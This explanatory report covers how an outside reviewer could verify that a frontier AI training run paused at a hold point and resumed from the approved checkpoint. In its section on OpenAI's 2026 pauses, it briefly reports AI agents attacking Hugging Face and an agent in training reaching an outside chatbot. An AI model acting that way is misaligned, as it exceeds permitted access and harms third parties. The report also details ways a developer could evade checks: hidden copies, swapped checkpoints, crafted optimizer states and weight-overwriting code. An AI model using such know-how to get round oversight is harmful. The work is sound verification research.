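# Verifying that a frontier AI training run stayed paused and resumed from the approved checkpoint

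## What a reviewer has to confirm at a hold point

A hold point is an agreed stage in the training of an AI model at which training must stop until an outside reviewer allows it to continue. Several proposals for AI oversight depend on hold points. In an international version, the developer (the company or state body that runs the training) would stop at the agreed stage, the reviewer (the staff of an international body) would evaluate the partly trained model, and training would resume only after approval. The rule is of little use unless the reviewer can check whether the developer followed it. Such checking is called verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as any process or tool that increases one party's confidence that another is following the rules, usually because it would detect a breach.

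A reviewer at a hold point has to confirm that training stopped during the review and that the resumed run started from the model under review. Each needs its own evidence because of how large training runs work. No international body does this checking today, and the pauses that AI laboratories announced in 2026 were their own decisions. A reviewer can draw on published designs and prototypes, and on older practice from arms control and nuclear licensing.

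### How a large training run works

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in steps. In each step, the chips take a batch of text, predict every next token (a word or a fragment of one), measure the error, and calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced that error. An algorithm called the optimizer then updates the weights, using these changes and the running averages it keeps of recent ones. These averages are called the optimizer state. Running a finished or frozen model to produce outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

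All worked numbers use Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B as the reference run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens of text, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. One copy of the weights in 16-bit format (two bytes per weight) takes up about 810 GB, a figure also calculated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). On the full cluster, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the whole run would take about 67 days of uninterrupted computing, and one step on the largest batch, 16 million tokens, would take about six seconds.

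The reference run dates from 2024 and is useful because Meta documented it. Current frontier runs are larger, and developers mostly don't disclose their size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has confident estimates of training compute for only some of the notable models it plots, because public data is lacking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that training compute doubled roughly every six months over a decade. If that pace held after 2024, a frontier run in 2026 would take more than ten times the operations of the reference run.

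No cluster of this size runs for two months without a fault. The chips work in lockstep, so the failure of one can force the whole job to restart. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the run at one moment from which training can resume. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for new settings and datasets. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Automation handled the rest, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. Much smaller projects automate restarts too. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a supervisor program that relaunches the run from the latest checkpoint after any crash, and stops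 only when it finds a marker for completion or for a deliberate halt.

Training runs routinely stop and restart, and a pause for review differs from other interruptions mainly in how long it lasts and who may end it.

To continue a run exactly, a developer needs its full training state, which includes more than the weights. *CropCop* (2026), a plant-disease recognition project that had to train in limited sessions, also saved the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generators, the position in the data, the step count and a fingerprint of the configuration. If part of the training state is missing, training can still proceed, but it becomes a different run. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition project that began each stage from the previous stage's weights with a fresh optimizer, and notes that data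 order, random state and optimizer averages can then differ from those of a single unbroken run. An evaluation at a hold point tests only the weights, so a developer could restore exactly the weights the reviewer tested and still continue with other data or settings.

Training continues after the text-prediction phase, called pre-training. The Llama Team put the model through six rounds of post-training to make it follow instructions and to improve particular skills. Many newer models also go through long periods of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, a grader or a program scores them, and the weights change according to the scores. A hold point can fall in any of these phases.

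### Where the term comes from

Engineers used hold points long before the idea was applied to AI. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon entry *Hold Point* reproduces definitions from the American Petroleum Institute's inspection codes for pressure vessels and piping. Both codes define a hold point as a point in a repair or alteration beyond which work may not proceed until the required inspection is done. The piping code also requires someone to verify the inspection before work continues.

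Nuclear regulators made the hold point a condition of the licence. *LC19* (2021), an inspection guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the licensee divides construction into stages and, where ONR specifies, needs ONR's consent to move from one stage to the next. ONR can also order a halt, after which work may not restart without its consent. The licensee's schedule must leave time for ONR to assess the safety documents, in addition to time for the licensee's own internal reviews. *Regulatory hold points*, a page from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, describes the process in Canada. The operator submits documents to show that the work is complete, the Commission's staff add a recommendation based on their own inspections, and the Commission or a designated officer removes the hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft *Licensing Process for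 Nuclear Installations* (2024) gives the first pouring of concrete as an example of a hold point.

Writers on AI governance have adopted this structure with few changes. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), the developer would evaluate the model repeatedly during months of training, and the regulator's board could force a pause if the model's abilities ran far ahead of the forecast. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists possible "pause checkpoints" (hold points, not saved files): before pre-training, after it, before internal use of the model, and before each grant of new access or resources. A supermajority of the project's board would have to vote to continue.

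The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, is closer to legal text. Article IV would require states to provide checkpoints on request and would let the treaty's technical body order a run to pause until that body judges it safe to proceed. The treaty would place runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations under supervision and prohibit larger ones, apart from special exemptions. The reference run is 38 times the upper limit, so it would normally be prohibited. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex still to be written.

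*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the parts of such a regime to taxation: governance writes the tax code, enforcement withholds tax from the payroll, and verification is the audit. Auditing a building site is easier than auditing an AI training run in one respect, because a half-built reactor stays where it is and can't be quickly duplicated. A half-trained model is a set of files that someone could copy overnight and continue training elsewhere.

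### Two claims that need separate proof

Suppose the reference run reaches a hold point at its midpoint and the review takes two weeks. When the review ends, the developer claims that nobody trained the model or any copy of it during those two weeks, and that the run has restarted from the weights the reviewer evaluated.

A developer could secretly continue training during the pause and still resume the declared run from the approved checkpoint. On the day the run stops, engineers could copy the training state to undeclared computers, meaning chips able to continue the run that the developer has not reported to the reviewer. The 810 GB of weights would take under five minutes to copy over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. If the hidden cluster were as large as the declared one, two weeks of training there would equal about a fifth of the whole run, and a cluster an eighth of that size would still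 add between 2 and 3%. On the last day of the pause, the engineers would load the original file in front of the reviewer, who would compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and find that it matches the hash from the day the run stopped. The match is evidence that the file is unchanged, but not that it was never copied, because copying a file doesn't change its contents or its hash. The developer would then have both an approved run and a more advanced model that nobody outside has examined.

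A developer can also keep to the pause and then resume from an unapproved checkpoint. Suppose the declared cluster stands idle for the full two weeks, as cameras, power meters and the chips' own telemetry (their readings of power draw and utilization) all show, and there is no hidden cluster. At the restart, the engineers load a checkpoint from a different branch of the run, which they trained before the hold on data they did not want to disclose. The branch has the same architecture, so its files are the same size and the chips draw much the same power when training resumes. The record of the two idle weeks is accurate, but it doesn't show which checkpoint the engineers loaded afterwards.

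Scher and Thiergart similarly treat finding a country's AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that an evaluation used the authentic model as separate goals, each with its own mechanisms. Verifying that training stopped requires both the search for chips and the check on known ones, because training could continue on a hidden cluster while the declared one sits idle. Verifying that the run resumed from the approved checkpoint requires the authenticity check, extended from the evaluation until the weights return to the cluster.

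### Whether the later weights descend from the approved ones

Even when both claims are true, the reviewer can lose track of the model within a day. If a chip fails the evening after the supervised restart, the cluster restarts by itself from whatever checkpoint the software selects. At the reference run's rate of interruptions, there would be about 260 such automatic restarts in the following thirty days. Any of them could load a different file, and supervising the first restart would not catch that.

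The reviewer still has to confirm lineage, the chain of training steps that leads from the approved checkpoint to the model the developer presents a month later. A hash of the approved file cannot confirm this, because training changes the weights and the file no longer matches after one six-second step. Honest developers also change their training plans during a run. The Llama Team adjusted the mix of training data several times during pre-training, adding non-English text, mathematics and more recent web pages. It made the final pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last phase, so that model's weights do not correspond to any single step. A lineage check has to accept such changes when the developer declares them and detect changes that the developer conceals.

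The weights alone give a reviewer only part of the evidence needed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that takes two checkpoints and judges whether they are related, meaning that both come from a common ancestor by ordinary post-training methods. The test could help expose a developer who swapped in a model trained separately from scratch. It would not expose a copy that went on training in secret during the hold, because that copy and the honest run both descend from the approved checkpoint, so "related" is the correct verdict for both. Evidence about the training steps themselves is more specific. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure in which a verifier checks a final checkpoint against a transcript of the updates and rejects it if it does not belong to that transcript. The reviewer or a trusted machine can also rerun a recorded piece of the computation to see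 whether it gives the recorded result.

### The parties, and what each has to protect

More access during an inspection gives the reviewer more assurance, but it also increases the developer's exposure, which is severe. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, published estimates put the cost of a run like the reference run between $60 million and $120 million, yet its main product fits on a single portable drive. The data, training code and architecture are also trade secrets, and may be military secrets if a state runs the project. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computers, could reveal other strategic information.

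Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would examine code and data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices or data out of the building. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working in a developer's offices, suggests that some developers might grant evaluators deeper access on site than remotely. It also warns that checking commitments to pace development may depend on access to internal systems and records, and to the staff who carry out the commitments. Both points are plausible conjectures so far. An honest developer has its own reason to cooperate, since it cannot clear itself of suspicion without evidence.

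How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume sophisticated and well-resourced states, which is prudent for an international hold point because the developer may be a state body or have its government's help. A state can control the building, the power supply and the staff whom the reviewer interviews, and it can write false logs. It can also attack attestation, the signed statements that hardware produces about what it is running. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracts the private key from a chip that reports its own location could fake the report.

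Current regulation requires far less. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk and, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, relies on developers' self-reports. The reference run used nearly four times the threshold, according to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

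## Agreeing what must stop during the hold

A reviewer can check a pause only against a rule about what has to stop. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governing computing power requires clear rules, because without them verification has no benchmark and nobody can know what counts as non-compliance. The word "paused" alone is too vague. A developer might stop the main run but keep training a copy of the model on a small dataset, or stop all training but use the frozen model to write training data for later. Whether either is a breach depends on what the two sides agreed beforehand.

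### What each activity does to the reviewer's task

Any version of the rule would bar further pre-training of the model under review, since preventing that is the purpose of the hold. Each extra day of pre-training on the full reference cluster would add about 1.5% to the run. It is less clear whether the developer may pre-train a different model on the same chips during the hold. If it may, the cluster will run at full load throughout the review, and the reviewer won't be able to tell from the load whether the paused run has resumed.

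RL is harder to separate from permitted work because everything before the weight update is inference and scoring. A developer allowed to run inference but not RL could generate and score attempts for two weeks, store them, and apply the updates within hours of approval. The stored attempts would become somewhat less useful as the updates changed the weights, since many RL methods work best on fresh attempts, but they would still give the developer a head start. The agreement should settle whether storing scored attempts counts as RL. If it does, the reviewer also has to check what the developer keeps from its inference jobs.

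Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually briefly and on a narrow set of examples, so it needs little computing. Ten billion tokens is a large fine-tuning set, but only 1/1,560 of the text in the reference run. Training on it would take about an hour on the full cluster, or about 16 hours on a sixteenth of it. A reviewer is unlikely to notice a job that small in two weeks of totals for power or chip time. Some methods leave the original weights untouched and train a small add-on file called an adapter, so a ban on changing the weights needs to mention adapters. The reviewer may not want a complete ban, because evaluators may want to fine-tune a copy to find out what the model could do after a little more training. The agreement could allow such jobs one at a time, with the reviewer's consent, and require the developer to delete the resulting models afterwards.

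Producing training data with the model can advance the project without changing any weights, because the developer can train on the output once the hold ends or use it during the hold to train a different model. Running a token through the model takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so in two weeks the reference cluster could in theory process about 10 trillion tokens. Real text generation is far slower, because the model writes each answer one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. Even a hundredth of the theoretical figure would be about 100 billion tokens, ten times the fine-tuning set above. If the agreement bars this, the reviewer has to know where the outputs of every inference job go, which means seeing storage as well as chips.

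Ordinary inference raises a different problem because it can load many copies of the weights, each a possible starting point for training. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so one 810 GB copy needs at least 11 chips and usually occupies two eight-chip servers. The whole reference cluster could hold about a thousand copies. Barring inference on the held model would disrupt little in the middle of pre-training, when no customer uses the model yet, but more at a later hold point, when staff may already rely on it for their own work. Inference on older, released models is a separate matter, because a developer with paying customers will insist on continuing it.

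Evaluation has to continue during the hold, because the hold exists to allow it. It runs inference on the model under review and produces scored attempts, which are the data RL trains on. The agreement should therefore bar the developer from training on the evaluation records. A hundred copies of the model running tests in parallel would occupy about 1,600 chips, a tenth of the reference cluster, so the developer could run the evaluations on machines set apart from the rest.

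The main reason to allow unrelated jobs on the same chips is money. If the cost of the reference run accrued evenly, two idle weeks would waste roughly $13 to 25 million, based on the published estimates. Some of the chips may also belong to a cloud company whose customers have nothing to do with the run and won't want an inspector reading their code. But the reviewer has to distinguish each job that continues from training.

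### Three definitions of a pause

The parties could agree to switch off the whole cluster, to stop only the run, or to bar weight updates to any descendant of the checkpoint, meaning any model trained from it.

| Definition | What may continue | What the reviewer has to check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster off | Nothing on the declared cluster; evaluation moves to other machines | That the declared chips are idle | Copies of the model at other sites |
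| This run stopped, other work allowed | Any job that counts as separate from the run | What each remaining job does | A copy of the run under another name |
| No weight updates to any descendant | Inference, evaluation, training of unrelated models | That nobody trains any copy, on any chips | Training from an earlier checkpoint; data stored for later |

Switching off the cluster is the easiest rule to check but the most expensive to follow. It also covers only that cluster, so a developer could train a copy of the model elsewhere without breaking the rule.

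Stopping only the named run causes little disruption, but the hold's effectiveness then depends on how the agreement defines a "run". Engineers can start the same training state under a new job name in minutes. If the agreement identifies the run by its name in the scheduling software, the copy counts as a different run and arguably doesn't breach the agreement.

The rule against updating any descendant comes closest to the purpose of the hold, because it applies to the model wherever its files are. It is also the hardest of these rules to verify, since the reviewer would need evidence about all copies on all computers. If the rule covers only descendants of the checkpoint saved at the hold, a developer could continue from one saved ten minutes earlier and claim to have complied. The rule should therefore cover every model that comes from any checkpoint of the run. This works for a hold during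 pre-training. An RL run, however, may have begun from a pre-trained model that the developer also uses in its products, and a rule that covered all of that model's descendants would freeze routine product updates. The drafters would have to name the starting point of the run in each case. They would also have to decide whether the rule covers averaging saved checkpoints, which yields a new model without any training and is how the Llama Team made its final pre-trained model.

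A workable agreement would probably combine a ban on updating any model from the run, on any hardware, with a requirement to keep the cluster idle except for machines set aside for evaluation. Any such update would be a breach, and the idle cluster would be evidence that the declared chips weren't being used for one. If the developer can't afford to leave the cluster idle, the reviewer has to accept either more intrusive checks on the remaining jobs or less certainty.

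### The scope of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026. Neither was a hold point, but both show how much the word "pause" leaves undefined.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports several kinds of pause. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Immediately after the incident, it paused inference by its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored some of this work "fairly quickly" and cleared the rest one workload at a time. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Many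 jobs involving Astra, a model not yet released, were also waiting to move to more secure systems. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

An outside reviewer could not have checked a pause on those terms. A model's intended use depends on the developer's plans, and the company alone decides which models are its "latest" and which runs are "smaller-scale". A limit on the number of operations or chips would have left less to judgement. OpenAI also gave no start date for the two weeks, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, places in late July.

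The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. Staff ended that run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September. This pause was much broader than the first, and unlike a hold for review, it also stopped evaluation. Its limits were still unclear, because "with tool-use" may apply only to inference or to all three activities. According to Kahn, Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, wrote on X that all inference for the most capable models had stopped, and did not mention tools.

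OpenAI said it would end the pause after confirming that it had closed the security gap and after its own testers had made further attempts to break the system. On 23 October it reported that it had met its own requirements and resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal inference restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when staff stopped the single affected run. The wider stop came later, on a date that OpenAI's 25 September announcement did not give. If it began on 25 September, it lasted six days, and the five-day difference would equal about 7% of the whole run on the reference cluster.

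IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports that it planned a new run instead. Under a rule about descendants, a reviewer would have had to ask which checkpoint the new run started from. If it started from the same pre-trained model as the abandoned run, a hold that covered only the abandoned run's checkpoints would not have applied to it, even though the two runs would be closely related.

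METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, examined part of OpenAI's systems that summer. Each sent one researcher for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. The dates probably overlap with the two-week pause in RL training, but the researchers were assessing the software that monitors OpenAI's agents, as it stood on or before 21 July, not whether training had stopped. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said that they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times'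 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

No outsider appears to have published confirmation that training stopped in either pause, so the evidence for both is OpenAI's word. That may well be accurate, and a company that announces its own pause has less reason to cheat than one that stops under a treaty. But the episodes don't test whether outsiders can verify a stop, even though two outsiders were working with the company's staff at about the right time.

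### What the developer declares when the hold begins

A written declaration, signed when the run stops, would settle most of the points that OpenAI's announcements left open. For the reference run it would need to cover at least the following:

- The sites. These include the data centre where the run took place, any other place that stores part of the training state, and the developer's other data centres with chips able to continue the run.
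- The chips, by serial number and location. For the reference run they would fill 2,048 servers of eight, and the list should also include spares and chips away for repair.
- Every copy of the checkpoint, including backups, copies on evaluation machines and copies in the memory of chips running inference. Earlier checkpoints of the same run belong on the list, as do fine-tuned and averaged versions.
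- The permitted jobs. For each one, the reviewer needs to know who owns it, which chips it uses, which models it loads, whether it changes any weights, and where its outputs go.
- The time and number of the last training step, and the step at which the developer saved the checkpoint for review.

The developer should also state that it has switched off automatic restarts, which could otherwise break the hold by accident.

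The reviewer can check parts of the declaration against independent records. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of computing hardware and checks on where chips are after they are sold. With such a registry, a reviewer could compare the developer's list of chips with the sellers' records. Finding chips that appear in neither source would require a separate search.

A declaration also reduces what an inspector has to prove. If an inspector finds a copy of the checkpoint on a server missing from the declared list, the omission is itself a breach, so the inspector doesn't have to show that anyone trained that copy. This works only if honest developers can correct the list easily, since engineers in a cluster of this size replace failed chips and move files all the time. The agreement should let the developer report such changes within a fixed period, perhaps a day, and should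 treat late reports differently from concealed changes.

The last item on the list needs the most precision. If each step takes six seconds, an hour's uncertainty about when training stopped means up to 600 more steps could have run. A run that halts between saves also loses any training done since the last checkpoint. The developer should therefore save a checkpoint at the final step, so that the evaluators test the model exactly as it stood when the hold began.

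## Recording the checkpoint when the run stops

After the developer saves a checkpoint at the final step before the pause, the reviewer needs a record that can identify it when the run restarts, perhaps weeks later. This record can be a 32-byte cryptographic value, which identifies the checkpoint without disclosing its contents. A full copy would also work, but few developers would agree to hand one over.

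### Hashes, salts and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, pads the file, cuts it into 64-byte blocks and processes them in order, mixing each block with the result from the one before. The result from the last block is the hash. Changing one bit of the file unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash.

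*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make a hash secure. Preimage resistance means that it is hard to find an input that produces a given hash, and collision resistance means that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. Collision resistance matters a great deal at a hold point because the developer creates the files. If collisions were easy to find, the developer could prepare two models with the same hash, submit one for evaluation and resume from the other. For SHA-256, the best general method of finding a collision takes about 2^128 attempts. Even at one arithmetic operation per attempt, that is as much computation as about nine trillion reference runs. Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so the agreement should name the hash function.

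A hash doesn't reveal the weights, because 32 bytes can't hold 810 GB of information and nobody can guess all 405 billion weights to find a match. But anyone can recover the step number from its hash, because an ordinary computer can hash every number up to ten million in seconds. If the model later leaks or the developer releases it, anyone with a plain hash of its weights can also confirm that it was the one under review.

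A salted commitment solves both problems. The developer draws a random 256-bit number r, called the salt, and hands over C = H(r ‖ m), the hash of the salt followed by the data m. Nobody can test a guess about the data without the salt. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the salt and the data, and the reviewer recalculates C. The developer can't open it with different data, because that would require a hash collision.

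A Merkle tree lets the reviewer check part of a large file without reading the rest. The program cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To prove that a piece belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reviewer checks that they produce the same root. The weights and optimizer state of the reference run total about 4,050 pieces of 1 GB, so the tree has 12 levels and a proof needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. Several machines can hash different pieces at the same time. If the file has changed by the restart, comparing the two trees also shows which pieces differ.

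### What belongs in the record

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a hash tree for a whole training run, to expose attackers who tamper with training data. The tree holds the model's set-up, the training function and hashes of the data. For each saved checkpoint, it also holds the step number, the weights and the list of data for the next steps, with space for "additional required information". In a large language model, the largest such item is the optimizer state.

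| Item | What could change unnoticed if the record left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself |
| Optimizer state | The direction and size of the next updates, and through them the weights |
| Data and position in the data | Which text the model learns from next, including text it has already seen |
| Random seeds | The order of the data, or the attempts a model samples in RL |
| Code | Everything the program does to the weights |
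| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, planned length of the run, the rules for splitting text into tokens |
| Step number | How much training the developer says the model has had, and its place in the learning-rate schedule |

A developer who could edit the optimizer state could use it to steer the weights. Adam and its variants, which most language-model developers use, keep two averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the calculated changes) and one of their squares. At each step, they move the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. In principle, a developer could load the approved weights in front of the reviewer, together with averages calculated to push every weight towards its value in another model. About fifty ordinary-looking steps, or five minutes on the reference cluster, would nearly complete the swap. Committing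 to the optimizer state when the run stops prevents the developer from substituting such averages at the restart. But a developer could also have planted them before the stop, and only a rerun of the last steps would show whether normal training produced them.

Changing the training code allows an even more direct swap of the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. If the record left out the code, such code could replace the model in the first step after the run resumes, even if everything else matched the record.

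At four bytes per token, the 15.6 trillion tokens of text in the reference run take up about 62 TB. The developer can hash them while preparing the data, leaving only the root and the current position to record at the stop. Each piece of text needs its own salt, because much of the text comes from public web pages and anyone could otherwise test whether a particular page was in the set. The developer can still make honest changes to the data plan, but has to declare them as additions to the committed list.

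In RL, much of the training data doesn't exist when the run stops, because the model produces it during training. The record can list the tasks, the grading program and any scored attempts in storage. It should include stored attempts whether or not the agreement allows them, because the developer could otherwise generate more during the pause and claim they existed before it.

The recorded step number doesn't prove how many steps the developer ran. As Berghoff notes, a developer can declare a normal number of steps between two checkpoints after running many more, and only repeating the computation would verify the number. Recording it still commits the developer to one account of the run.

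The commitments to these items can be combined into one. For each item X, the developer calculates

d_X = H(label_X ‖ r_X ‖ root_X)

where label_X is the item's name, r_X is a salt used only for that item, and root_X is the root of the item's Merkle tree (for something as small as the step number, the item itself). The combined commitment is

C = H(N ‖ d_weights ‖ d_optimizer ‖ d_data ‖ d_seeds ‖ d_code ‖ d_settings ‖ d_step)

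where N is a random number that the reviewer issues when the run stops. Separate salts let the developer open one item and keep the others closed. To show the reviewer the settings, for example, it reveals the settings and their salt and supplies the other six d values as they are. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the same approach for computations among several parties, where each party receives its own items and a single hash that stands for everyone else's.

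### How long the hashing takes

The optimizer state is four times the size of the weights, because it holds two 32-bit averages for each weight, which take eight bytes, while the weight itself takes two bytes. That gives 810 GB of weights and about 3.2 TB of optimizer state, or 4.05 TB in total. Many runs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training, which would replace the 810 GB with 1.6 TB.

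Published hashing speeds vary widely. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per weight, that is about 0.25 GB per second, and the full 4.05 TB would take about four and a half hours. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lists 2.1 seconds to sign a 14 GB model, or about 6.7 GB per second. At that speed, the weights take two minutes and the optimizer state eight. The difference comes largely from parallel work, as Sigstore's benchmark machine has 48 virtual processors and hashes 1 GB pieces at the same time.

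The machine also has to read the files, which can take longer than hashing them. Reading the weights and optimizer state over a 25-gigabit-per-second link takes about 22 minutes, and a single machine with fast processors could hash them as they arrive. If the 2,048 servers each hashed their own share of about 2 GB, they would finish in seconds. Gan and Ghodsi hash models directly in the memory of the AI chips, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

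Even a delay of four and a half hours is short compared with a two-week hold, so the reviewer can choose the method based on security rather than speed.

### Putting the pieces in a fixed order

When the run stops, thousands of chips each save part of the training state. The same weights give a different hash if the hashing program reads them in another order or number format, so both sides need to agree in advance how to put the parts together.

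Companies that publish models have met a simpler form of this problem. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing all the model's files with a hash for each, in a standard form that one root hash can represent. For very large models, the list can include hashes for parts of files. The publisher then signs the list with a private key, producing a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model unaltered.

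The format has spread quickly. According to CoSAI, every model Nvidia has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries such a signature, and Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains how outsiders can check one. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have adopted model signing, and that new working groups are studying integrity checks on AI chips and records of a model's whole history. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically at upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

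These tools are designed for an honest publisher and protect users from someone who alters the model before it reaches them. At a hold point, the publisher is the developer under suspicion. Its signature is still useful because it can't later disown the value it signed. However, the listed hashes are unsalted, so a hold would need a salted version.

File hashes can also change when the weights have not. If some chips fail during the review and the engineers restart on fewer, the software divides the state differently, which may change every hash. To avoid this, the hashing program should go through the weights by name and position in the model, write them in a fixed number format, and cut the result into equal pieces, regardless of which chip held what. The optimizer state can follow the same order. File hashes are good enough for the code and settings.

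### Who runs the program

If the developer's engineers run the hashing program and report the result, the reviewer learns only that they know some 32-byte value, which could be the hash of another file. It would be better to run the program on a machine that both sides control. Baker and colleagues describe a computer that the developer guards so that nobody misuses the information on it, and from which the reviewer may take only a cryptographic hash. In their example, the computer holds training code and information on how the developer divides its computing power among projects, and they note that weights would typically need a cluster. But hashing takes little compute, and by the figures above a single well-connected server could do it. Both sides would inspect the server and the program beforehand, and the developer would check that nothing larger than the hash left the room.

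A trusted execution environment can do the same job without a supervised machine. It is a shielded part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of what it ran. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the environment hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the hash together with a fresh number, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The reviewer then has to trust the chip's maker and rely on the signing key staying secret.

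Neither arrangement shows where the file came from. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates the integrity of stored data from the correctness of the training computation, and uses hashes to check only the first. A developer could stop the run, put a weaker decoy in the checkpoint folder, and let the reviewer hash that. Reading the weights directly from chip memory as the run stops would make this swap harder. So would requiring the developer to file a commitment every day of the run, because a decoy would then have to be consistent with weeks of earlier commitments. The most direct way to test that consistency is to rerun the training from the last filed checkpoint to the stop.

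### Who keeps the value and the time

The commitment should be stored in at least two places that the developer doesn't control. The reviewer keeps one copy, and an append-only log is a good place for another. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes such a log for models. It stores each signature and its short-lived certificate so that a rogue insider can't issue a model in the company's name unnoticed.

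A log entry shows that the commitment existed by the time of the entry. Because the commitment depends on the reviewer's random number N, someone must have calculated it after the reviewer issued N. If the reviewer issues N when the run stops and the entry appears an hour later, the commitment was calculated within that hour. The checkpoint file could still be older, since a developer can combine a new number with an old checkpoint.

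The log entry should also come before the first evaluation question. Otherwise, the developer could learn what the evaluators ask and then choose which checkpoint to submit. CoSAI similarly recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

A government might object to a public log, because even a salted value shows that a hold took place and when. In that case, the treaty body could run the log and let only member states read it. A restricted log is easier to change secretly than a public one, so several members should keep their own copies. The agreement should also require the developer to keep the salts, and it should treat a refusal to reveal them as a breach, because the commitment can't be checked without them.

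### Whether to keep a sealed copy

A hash can show that a file has changed, but it can't restore the original. If the approved checkpoint is damaged during the review, the developer would have to resume from an earlier checkpoint, which might need its own review. Keeping a complete copy under seal avoids this and lets the reviewer test the same model again if someone later finds a new danger.

Storing the checkpoint is cheap. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a 2 TB drive, so three drives for the reference run would have cost $270. The difficulty is that the drives would hold the product of a run that cost at least $60 million.

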